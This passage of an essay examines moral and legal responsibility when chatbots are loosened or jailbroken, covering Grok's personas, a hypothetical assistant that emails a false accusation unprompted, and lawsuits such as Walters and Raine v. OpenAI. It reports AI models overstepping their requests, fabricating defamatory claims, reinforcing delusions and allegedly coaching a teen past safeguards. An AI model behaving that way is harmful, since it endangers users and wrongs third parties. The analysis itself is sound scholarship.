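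OpenAI delayed the mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and some investors thought the profit too small for the risk. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, so a company that relaxes one rule may unintentionally weaken others.

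The age estimates were wrong for about 10 percent of users, according to The Next Web. Telepolis reports an error rate of about 12 percent at one stage, and up to 100 million weekly users under 18. If the system missed 12 percent of them, up to 12 million minors would have had access to erotica. OpenAI could have lowered that number by treating anyone whose age was in doubt as a minor, but more adults would then have had to submit a document or a photograph of their face.

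An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* attributed the delay to higher-priority work and said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, published in Brazil in September 2026, reports that the mode still had no launch date.

The age checks remain in use without the feature they were supposed to make possible. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Tangermann judged from early impressions that the teen version was unlikely to improve matters much (*ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the age-detection system may classify an account as a teenager's even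 if its owner has given an adult birth date (*OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式*, 2026).

OpenAI never launched adult mode, so nobody knows whether its limits would have worked. The plan is still evidence of what one large developer thought it needed before it could loosen its rules responsibly, and of how hard it found the work.

### Choosing a risk for oneself and for others

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. Under this principle, a woman who wants a chatbot to shout at her on the drive home needs no reason beyond enjoying it. However, Mill explicitly excluded children from the principle, and it does not entitle anyone to put others at risk.

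Overcautious refusals give customers another reason to want looser limits. The writer in Grosse and Ebert's survey legitimately needed a violent scene, and a model that softens every cruel character is a poor tool for a crime novelist. This is a good argument for letting models write fiction about dark subjects, but a much weaker one for the unhinged mode, because a model that screams at the novelist doesn't help her write a convincing murderer. A developer could help her by teaching the model to distinguish a story from a real request for help.

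Artists may reasonably reply that they cannot specify in advance what they need, because the best material is often something they would never have thought to request. This is why some would reject any list of approved subjects. But an artist working in private can discard disturbing drafts and keep the useful ones. Readers of Grok's posts in July 2025 could not screen them first. The looser limits did not benefit those readers, the people the posts insulted, or the people whose photographs users later had Grok sexualise.

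Mill's principle is harder to apply to vulnerable users, because some of them are adults who choose the mode themselves. When Common Sense Media's testers described symptoms of paranoia and psychosis, Grok agreed with the delusions and added new conspiratorial ideas. A person with such symptoms can select the conspiracist character as easily as anyone else, but may be unable to treat it as a joke. Banning the character would heavily restrict all users to protect a few. A less restrictive option would be for the model to drop the role when a user seems to believe it, but xAI would have to detect the signs its chatbot missed in these tests.

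A customer accepts a tiny chance of a terrible reply in one conversation, but a company that handles millions of conversations can expect somebody to receive such a reply. It can't claim to be surprised if its own tests produced similar replies, or if it chose not to run tests.

### What a warning can excuse

xAI warns in its terms of service that Grok may produce coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence, depending on how someone uses it. An adult who has read this, chosen Grok's unhinged voice and heard it swear has little reason to complain. The user knew the risk and could have picked another voice, and nobody else heard the result. This doesn't settle whether such a disclaimer would protect a company in court.

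A warning to expect crude humour is less adequate for someone who picks the therapist persona. Common Sense Media found that Grok discouraged testers from seeking professional help, and a person who was told to expect crude humour has not agreed to bad advice about an illness. People can consent only to risks they understand. A teenager who chose Good Rudi did not consent to hearing an adult character's voice, whatever the terms of service contain, and someone who comes across Grok's output on X may never have seen those terms.

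A warning also cannot replace a repair. A toymaker that learns that the wheels come off its cars and choke children must fix the wheels, even if it has printed a warning on the box. Similarly, if xAI knows that a particular instruction makes Grok repeat hate speech, and it could remove that instruction in a few minutes, telling users to expect offensive language does not excuse leaving it in. A warning is a better excuse for risks that the developer cannot remove without destroying what the customer wants, such as the risk that a voice designed to be insulting will hurt the listener's feelings.

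Warnings could also be much more informative. A developer could show one when a user switches modes, describe the kinds of reply to expect, and report how often its own tests produced something worse. Drug companies similarly list side effects by frequency, because "may cause headaches" means little to a patient who doesn't know whether that happens to one person in ten or one in 10,000.

Selling loosened models is easiest to defend when a verified adult turns the mode on, the replies stay private, the subject is fiction or play, and the user can leave at once. The defence also depends on the developer having measured how often the model goes beyond the advertised behaviour. Selling them is hardest to defend when the replies reach strangers, the looser behaviour is the default, or the character offers advice that someone may follow. xAI's unhinged voice would meet most of the conditions for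 selling it if the company checked ages properly and published its test results. A public account that copies the tone of whoever is talking to it could not meet them even with a perfect age check, because the people it insults may never have used it.

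## Who is morally responsible for a provoked response?

Philosophers usually hold that someone is to blame for a harm only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Few people would blame a woman who steps on a stranger's foot because somebody pushed her, since she had no control. Few would blame a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the bottle, since the nurse had no way of knowing.

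Unpredictable models seem to weaken both conditions. The person who sends an incantation doesn't choose the words of the reply, and neither the sender nor the developer can predict them. If the reply hurts somebody, both can truthfully say that they didn't write it or foresee it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary machines, whose operators learn from the manufacturer's instructions what the machine will do and take on responsibility along with control. A man who burns down his house with a candle that behaved normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

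When a machine learns while in use, there may be nobody with enough control over it to bear responsibility for what it does. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building controlled it either. Matthias thought society could avoid the gap only by giving up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic.

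A jailbreak fits his scheme oddly because the old rules produce two candidates for blame, whereas in the lift they produced none. The user has departed from the developer's instructions, which points to the operator, but the safeguards have also failed, which points to the manufacturer.

The knowledge condition is also easier to meet for chatbots than for the lift, because the parameters of a commercial model generally stay fixed between updates. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers use and measure how often it fails. Blame also doesn't require exact foresight. A man who drops bottles from a roof into a busy street doesn't know whom he will hit, if anyone, but he knows what kind of harm to expect.

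A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but he can still be responsible because he was in control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. Similarly, a user who cannot control a model's reply can still decide whether to send the prompt and whether to connect the model to anything important.

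Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. He treats that as a separate point, but with chatbots it is often the main one, because developers have found many of the dangers in their own tests. The responsibility gap then covers only harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, even after careful testing. The Icaro poems may have been such a surprise when the researchers first tried them, but a developer that has read the results now has reason to expect the same kind of harm.

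Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts other philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they are a serious problem. Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to cover new technology. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, would sometimes welcome a gap, because a machine could spare people the burden of choices in which every option wrongs someone, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. That relief may be welcome in a hospital, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun faces no such choice.

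Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), makes the most developed case that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they did anything wrong. Engineers, testers and users may all meet this standard after a single accident.

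This is a good account of what people owe someone they have hurt, but it fills the gap with something weaker than blame. Matthias was asking who could justly be resented or penalized. A family that learns that eleven people each owe it an explanation, but none of them did anything wrong, may feel that the gap remains.

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) considers whether the model itself can be morally responsible, using conditions proposed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Under these conditions, an agent can bear moral responsibility only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai grants that a language model arguably faces such choices and can judge them, but concludes that AI systems fail the test, mainly because of the control condition. A user who has just overridden a model's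 refusal by rewording the request has little basis for claiming that the model was free to refuse.

### One message and four people

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that can read and send its customers' email. Diane, who runs the product, approved its release. Anna, a hobbyist, finds a jailbreak for it after several evenings of trial and error and sends it to her friend Sam, who posts it on a forum with thousands of members. Una sees it there and uses it at work to get a rude poem about her manager for a private laugh. The assistant writes the poem. It then emails the whole office, without being asked, to accuse the manager of theft. His employer suspends him for two weeks before finding that the accusation is false.

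| Person | What they knew beforehand | What they could easily have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, who wrote the jailbreak | It had once made the assistant send a message she hadn't asked for, and she told Sam so | Kept it to herself or told the company |
| Sam, who shared it | What Anna had told him | Left it off the forum |
| Una, who ran it | Sam's post mentioned that the assistant "sometimes goes off on its own" | Disconnected her email first |
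| Diane, who approved the product | In tests, a jailbroken assistant did something unrequested in one session out of 50 | Made the assistant ask before sending anything |

None of them wanted to hurt the manager, so any blame has to be for some kind of carelessness. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that American states have drawn on, distinguishes two kinds. Recklessness is knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

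Una read Sam's warning and went ahead, which makes her reckless. If she had missed the warning and never thought that the assistant might send something by itself, she would be negligent at most. Whether a one in 50 chance counts as substantial depends on how bad the result would be. Nobody would worry about that chance of a spelling mistake, but it is a high chance of a false accusation to take for a joke. A tester who ran the same prompt with an empty inbox and no contacts would have had a better reason and taken a smaller risk.

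Diane had a better reason than Una, since the assistant is useful to a great many people, but she also took a much larger risk. If 5,000 customers a month each run a jailbreak once, she should expect about 100 unrequested actions a month. She knew that some of these would be emails, though not that one would be about Una's manager. In her defence, an assistant that asks permission for every message is tiresome, and most customers never jailbreak anything. But she could have required permission only for messages to more than ten people, which would have barely inconvenienced customers and would have stopped this email.

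### Does Una's choice excuse the others?

Anna and Sam can both point out that nothing would have happened if Una had left the prompt alone. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined this sort of defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken and starts a fire. As the fire is about to die out, a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire. A free, informed and deliberate act intended to cause harm generally breaks the causal connection between that harm and what other people did earlier, whereas a breeze that fanned the flames would not have broken it.

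Una acted freely, but she didn't mean to accuse anybody and didn't know she was about to. Her choice is therefore closer to the breeze than to the petrol, so Anna and Sam remain among the causes of what happened. If Una had used the jailbreak to ruin her manager on purpose, they would no longer count as causes. Strangely, this gives the people who supplied a jailbreak a better defence when a malicious person uses it than when a foolish one does.

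Hart and Honoré recognise that people can also be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, particularly if it was their job to prevent it. If a decorator working alone in a client's house goes out and leaves the door unlocked, and a thief walks in, the decorator has to answer to the owner even though the thief chose to steal. Diane is in the same position as the decorator. Her company builds safeguards because it expects attacks, so a successful attack cannot excuse her for leaving the assistant able to do so much damage.

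Anna and Sam had no such job. In the malicious version of the case, the question is whether they were complicit, meaning responsible for contributing to a wrong that another person committed. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), look mainly at whether someone contributed voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), puts more weight on whether the person meant to take part, and does not require that their contribution affected the outcome.

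If Una had written on the forum that she wanted her manager sacked, and Sam had replied with the jailbreak, he would be complicit on either account. Posting it for thousands of strangers is harder to classify. Sam should have known that some of them would misuse it, which may be enough for Lepora and Goodin, but he had no part in anybody's plan, so Kutz's test is much harder to meet. It seems more accurate to call him reckless. He knew that the tool was risky and didn't care who picked it up. (A jailbreak's publication may also do some good, and whether that good can outweigh the risk is a separate question.)

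Anna told only Sam about the jailbreak, and she warned him. If she had no reason to think he would post it, she did little wrong. But if Sam posts everything he receives, she is almost as responsible as if she had posted it herself.

### Why blame doesn't run out

Someone can be fully responsible for a harm without being solely responsible for it, so blaming Diane need not reduce Una's blame. Kiener rejects the common idea that each harm carries a fixed amount of blame to be divided, and quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death.

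In the office case, the assistant would have worked normally without Una's prompt, and the prompt would have produced only a poem without Diane's decision. Kiener calls this joint causation and thinks it is the most common pattern when AI causes harm. He is less sure how much responsibility each contributor bears, because that depends on what causation is. If causing something means supplying the energy that brings it about, each person supplied only some of it, but if it means making the difference between the thing happening and not happening, each made all the difference. On either theory, both have to answer to the manager, though one may have a stronger obligation to do so.

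Compensation can be divided. If the suspension cost the manager £1,200, Una could pay £600 and Diane's company the other £600 to repay him in full. How courts would divide such a loss is a question of law. But discovering that Diane was reckless is no reason to excuse Una, because it doesn't change what Una did.

One person's conduct can still change how much blame another deserves by changing what the other had reason to believe. If the company had advertised that the assistant never sends anything without permission, Una would have had some reason to ignore Sam's warning, and she would be less to blame. That would be because of what she had been led to expect, not because Diane had taken a share of the blame.

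Another of Sam's excuses, common among people who pass on jailbreaks, is that somebody else would have posted the jailbreak if he hadn't. Kiener considers cases in which a backup would have caused a harm if someone else hadn't already done so. He holds that whoever actually caused the harm is responsible for it, and that the existence of a backup doesn't reduce that person's responsibility. Suppose another member posted the same jailbreak an hour later, and Una never saw the post. Sam is responsible for the email and the other member is not, although both did the same careless thing.

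### Moral luck

Leo, who sits next to Una, read Sam's post too. He sent the same prompt on the same afternoon, with his email connected. His assistant refused, and he went back to work. The only difference between him and Una is a random draw inside the company's software.

Whether Una is more to blame than Leo is a question of moral luck, a problem that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes it as a conflict between the Control Principle and the way people judge each other in practice. Under the principle, people can be morally judged only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on things they control, so nobody should judge two people differently if they differ only through luck. Yet people routinely do, as when they condemn a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped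 and fell just as the bullet arrived.

Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, and Una was subject to all of them. She was unlucky in how things turned out. She was also unlucky in her circumstances, since many people who would have tried the prompt never saw the post. Her fondness for pranks may owe a good deal to her genes and upbringing, which she did not choose. The fourth kind of luck is known to philosophers as the problem of free will. If earlier events cause everything a person does, her decision resulted from a history that began before she was born.

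#### The case for equal blame

Una and Leo had the same information, took the same risk and had equally poor reasons for taking it. Neither could influence the draw. Adam Smith held that praise and blame must ultimately depend on what a person intends, and many later philosophers have said something similar about luck in results. Enoch and Marmor (2007) argue in *The case against moral luck* against morally distinguishing a reckless driver who kills someone from one who gets home safely.

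Those who take this side need to explain why Una still seems worse. Zimmerman answers that blame has both a scope and a degree. Una is to blame for more things than Leo, including a false accusation and a man's suspension. But she is no more blameworthy than Leo, just as a thief who finds £500 in a stolen wallet is no more dishonest than one who finds £5.

Results can also mislead observers. Drivers who hit a child were probably going faster, on average, than drivers who didn't, so people naturally read the accident as a sign of carelessness. The experimental philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found evidence of this habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who compared two people whose actions differed only in outcome tended to blame them equally. Participants who read about only one of the two gave more blame when the outcome was worse, almost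 entirely because they assumed the person had been more negligent.

That habit is sometimes sensible with chatbots. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in 50, and half of its users send it once while the other half send it 100 times. Each persistent user has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply, while each of the others has a 2 percent chance. About 98 percent of the people who get a harmful reply will therefore be persistent users, so an outsider who sees only the reply has good reason to suspect that the user kept trying. But a developer has records of every attempt and would see that Una and Leo each pressed the button once.

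#### The case for unequal blame

Nagel did not think that the difference was a trick of perspective. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his example of a parent who leaves the baby's bath running. On the way back up the stairs, before knowing the outcome, the parent can already say that this was a terrible thing to do if the baby has drowned, and only careless otherwise. Una could have made the same sort of judgement as she waited for the reply. The example is evidence against the idea that people simply infer carelessness from bad results, because the parent already knows exactly how careless they were.

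Another objection is that the Control Principle is hard to limit once someone accepts it. If luck in results doesn't count, it is not obvious why luck in circumstances should. Zimmerman accepts that neither counts. On his view, a man who would have run the jailbreak if he had seen Sam's post, but never saw it, is as blameworthy as Una, although there is nothing in particular that he is to blame for. Most people will find that hard to believe. Nagel thought that applying the principle consistently leaves no room for anyone to judge anyone else fairly. Hartman argues instead, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, that luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy a person is.

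Williams was more interested in how things look to the person who acted. His lorry driver, though not at fault, will feel something that a passer-by who saw the accident will not. Williams called this agent-regret, and thought it often includes a wish to make amends. If Una felt no worse about the email than Leo did, something would be wrong with her.

Philosophers who reject moral luck can accept that. Susan Wolf describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice demands. Una would show it by telling the whole office that the accusation was false and apologising to her manager in person. Michael Moore and others reply that if Una ought to blame herself more than Leo blames himself, it is hard to see why everyone else should not blame her more too.

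The case for equal blame seems stronger here than it does for drivers. Two drivers always differ in something, such as their speed or when they looked away, and those differences can affect our judgement without our noticing. Una and Leo sent identical text to identical software. They can be equally to blame for running the prompt and still have different obligations afterwards. Una owes an apology and a correction, while Leo owes neither because what he did hurt nobody.

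If that is right, a company that suspends only customers whose jailbreaks led to harm is punishing people on the basis of a random number. It has both Una's and Leo's prompts, so it could treat them alike. Henning Jensen gives a practical reason for being more lenient with people whose risks cause no harm. Everybody takes some careless risks, and a society that punished all of them as harshly as the few that cause harm would make ordinary life impossible. His reason applies better to a moment's inattention while driving than to a jailbreak, which is deliberate.

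### Less credit, the same blame

Suppose Una's poem had been good enough for a magazine to print. She would deserve very little praise, since she only pasted in somebody else's prompt, yet pasting it in was enough to make her blameworthy for the email. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that this pattern holds for generative AI in general. A person can deserve blame for a bad result merely by being reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for a good one, they must have put in effort, shown talent or made a sacrifice. AI reduces the effort and talent that good work requires, so its users deserve less credit for that work, but they have the same duty to be careful.

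This asymmetry between credit and blame predates computers. Someone who serves guests a shop-bought cake gets no credit for baking it, but is blamed if he forgot to ask about nut allergies. AI extends the asymmetry to more of life. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn of "achievement gaps", in which employees answer for an AI system's mistakes while nobody gets credit for its successes. They do not claim that users are to blame for every bad output. A careful user who gets an unexpectedly bad output has been neither reckless nor negligent, and so does not meet the standard for blame.

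Anna's position is more interesting than Una's because Anna worked for her result. People who find jailbreaks often want credit for the discovery, and it may well have taken skill. But the better Anna understood what her prompt would do, the less she can plead ignorance of its effects. If she found it by luck and doesn't know why it works, she has a better excuse but less claim to credit.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, think that no single party is responsible for what a model writes. They also object to the idea of the prompter as a "clever wizard" who unlocks a model's powers by ingenuity. They consider this idea false, and harmful because it encourages people to polish their prompts instead of learning enough about the subject to judge the answers.

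Germani and Spitale hold four parties responsible. Developers decide what a model can produce and what it will refuse. Institutions, such as hospitals and newspapers, decide where people use it and who checks the results. Users write the prompts, and societies set the laws and customs that govern the rest. In their example, a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works, then presents the result as an impartial review of the evidence. The user is to blame for rigging the question. The developer shares responsibility if the model complies or invents references, and so does an institution that acts on the review without checking it. Germani and Spitale insist that sharing responsibility does not reduce it, and that the parties don't all bear it equally.

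Their scheme includes someone the table left out of the office case, the employer who let staff connect an assistant to the company's email without any rules. But it is too coarse about users, because it assumes that the user writes the prompt. Most of the difficulty with jailbreaks arises because one person writes the prompt, another spreads it and a third runs it. The scheme is also better at assigning duties in advance than blame afterwards. The manager can demand an apology from Una or from Diane's company, but "society" has no representative who could give him one.

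### Whom do people actually blame?

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,153 participants judged cases where an AI system had made a harmful decision about someone. Participants blamed both the developers and the users heavily. Blame for developers depended largely on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how much harm it did. Simple explanations of the decision made no difference unless they were plainly discriminatory, which increased blame for the developers and users but not for the machine.

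Blame for the machine followed a different pattern. It depended on whether a participant thought blaming a machine made any sense, while fairness and harm had little or no effect. Participants who thought it made sense blamed the machine about as much as they blamed the people involved, and the rest didn't blame it. Lima and colleagues had suspected that machines attract more blame when they seem more autonomous, but their attempt to vary how autonomous the system seemed did not work, so that question remains open.

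Nobody in those cases had provoked the system. Two other pieces of research, both on chatbots, are closer to the case of a provoked response. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. Some named the company or its developers, some the model and some the user, and many said responsibility was shared or unclear.

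*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, a site where people write characters for other people to talk to. This resembles Anna and Una's situation, because one person's text shapes the replies another person receives. The posts showed no clear agreement on whether the platform, the character's creator or the user was responsible for unwelcome replies. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are not a cross-section of its users, and 34 participants are too few to measure how common any view is, but both groups were divided.

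These studies help predict how the public will react to the next incident, but they don't show who deserves the blame. Matthias never doubted that people would find someone to be angry with after an accident. He asked whether the anger would be just, and a survey cannot answer that. People's opinions also shift with things that should make no difference. For example, Kneer and Machery's participants judged the same act more harshly when they had no other case to compare it with.

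Companies can also influence those opinions. Kieserman and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users quickly taught to post racist abuse. Some public discussion shifted the blame from Microsoft to those users or to Tay itself, as if it were an unruly creature and not a product Microsoft had decided to release. Musk invited people to think about his chatbot Grok in much the same way when he said it had been "too compliant to user prompts."

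## Who is legally liable for a provoked response?

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot, which Moffatt had done nothing to provoke, replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, a rule given on another page of its site, and it refused to pay.

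In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove negligent misrepresentation, a claimant must show that someone carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

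The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how simple a case can be when a user asks an ordinary question and believes the answer. When the user has provoked the answer, the company can also argue that the user had good reason to disbelieve it, was really the one who produced it, or misused the product. Several people can each be fully to blame morally, but a claimant in court has to prove each element of a particular legal wrong. The user's conduct helps the company only if it bears on one of those elements or supports a recognised defence.

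### An answer that its reader did not believe

On 3 May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had just sued the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT gave an accurate summary when Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, but when he gave it a link to the document in a new conversation, it replied that it had no access to the internet.

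Riehl sent the link again. This time ChatGPT claimed to have read the document, then summarised an embezzlement case that did not exist. When he sent the link a third time, ChatGPT named the accused as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's, and made up a paragraph of the complaint about him. The next day both men entered the same words, but neither could reproduce the mistake.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Riehl had not used a jailbreak, but OpenAI stressed that he had "pushed" for an answer after ChatGPT had replied that it could not give one. The company also pointed to the instruction in its terms of use to check replies for accuracy, and to a warning under the text box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people.

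Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasons at length. A statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it had done so again. Because he never believed the accusation, it had no defamatory meaning in law.

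The judge also found no fault by OpenAI. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He could not prove this, and he conceded that he had suffered no loss. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer said they were considering their options.

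Riehl's persistence mattered in this case only as evidence of what he knew. The court did not hold that a user who presses a chatbot for an answer takes over responsibility for it. If Riehl had sent a screenshot to Walters's employer, and the employer had never used ChatGPT or seen the lawsuit, the employer might well have believed the accusation. The warning under Riehl's text box would have been a weaker defence in that case, though Walters would still have had to prove fault.

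Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes the talk show host's best argument about the warnings, that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and people reasonably expect research tools to give them facts. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there will be no more lawsuits of this kind. The post adds that judging OpenAI by its industry's normal practice is a problem because a leading company largely sets that practice.

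### Who makes the copy?

Copyright liability does not depend on whether anyone believed the output. The court has to decide who copied the protected work, so a company has a different reason to argue that the user is responsible.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the words of well-known songs and received large parts of them verbatim. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns and do not store copies. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI also argued that users are responsible for any infringement because outputs appear only in response to their prompts.

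The Munich regional court rejected that argument on 11 November 2025. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this," it said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons. The prompts were simple, while OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data and trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' design and what they memorised. The models therefore determined the specific content of the output.

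The court also found an infringement that happened before anyone typed a prompt. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court held that a model that has memorised a text already contains a reproduction of it. German law lets companies copy works to assemble material for text and data mining, but the court held that this permission did not cover the training itself. If the court is right, a developer cannot fully defend itself by pointing to the user's prompt, however clever, because the user only revealed a copy that the developer had already made.

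GEMA won only part of its case. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT damaged the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment was not final, and in *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart, expected the case to go to higher courts.

The reference to simple prompts means that another case could end differently. Someone who types in most of a song and asks for the last line has supplied much of the copy. OpenAI makes a similar argument against The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023.

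The Times had filed many examples of ChatGPT and the model behind it repeating the newspaper's articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said the results took tens of thousands of attempts and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use and sometimes included passages from the articles. The Times answered that it had only used the opening words of its own articles to find out what OpenAI had copied.

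Some of the examples needed less than that. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which a user said a paywall was blocking an article and asked for its first paragraph, which the chatbot supplied. The explanation was a pretence if somebody working for the Times wrote it, but a reader without a subscription could have sent the same message truthfully.

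OpenAI's accusation is most relevant to the claim of contributory infringement, under which a company is liable for other people's copying. A newspaper cannot infringe its own copyright, so replies its testers extracted do not prove that any user infringed it. The accusation is a weaker defense against the claim that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models, because that copying did not depend on anyone's prompt. Whether American law permits that copying as fair use is a separate dispute.

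In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main infringement claims to proceed, including the contributory infringement claim, and dismissed some others. At that stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim, so he did not decide whether the prompts were deceptive.

Ordinary users' conversations may provide better evidence. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The news publishers wanted them partly to answer the hacking accusation. If one conversation in a million repeated a Times article, the sample should contain about 20 such conversations. If it contained none, OpenAI could argue more convincingly that only the newspaper's own efforts had produced the copies.

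### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about wanting to die. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents accuse OpenAI of selling a defectively designed product and failing to warn people of its dangers. They bring both claims under negligence and under strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him instructions for suicide.

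OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes the company's claim that the harm resulted at least in part from the boy's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death, saying that the boy had shown risk factors for years beforehand and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

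OpenAI also relied on its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. According to Storyboard18, the company argued that the boy had broken another term by bypassing its protective measures. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him what kind of explanation would let it answer. If they can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that he came up with the workaround himself. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

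Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer using this defence must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms make this harder to prove, because a company that forbids people to use its chatbot for self-harm has foreseen that some of them will try. The many referrals to help can also support either side, because they suggest both that the safeguard worked repeatedly and that the system had repeatedly detected a person in danger.

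Misuse that falls short of this bar can still reduce what a company pays. If a jury in a product case values the harm at $1 million and assigns 30 percent of the fault to the user, the company owes $700,000. If the user is 16, the jury would judge their conduct by what it can reasonably expect of someone that age.

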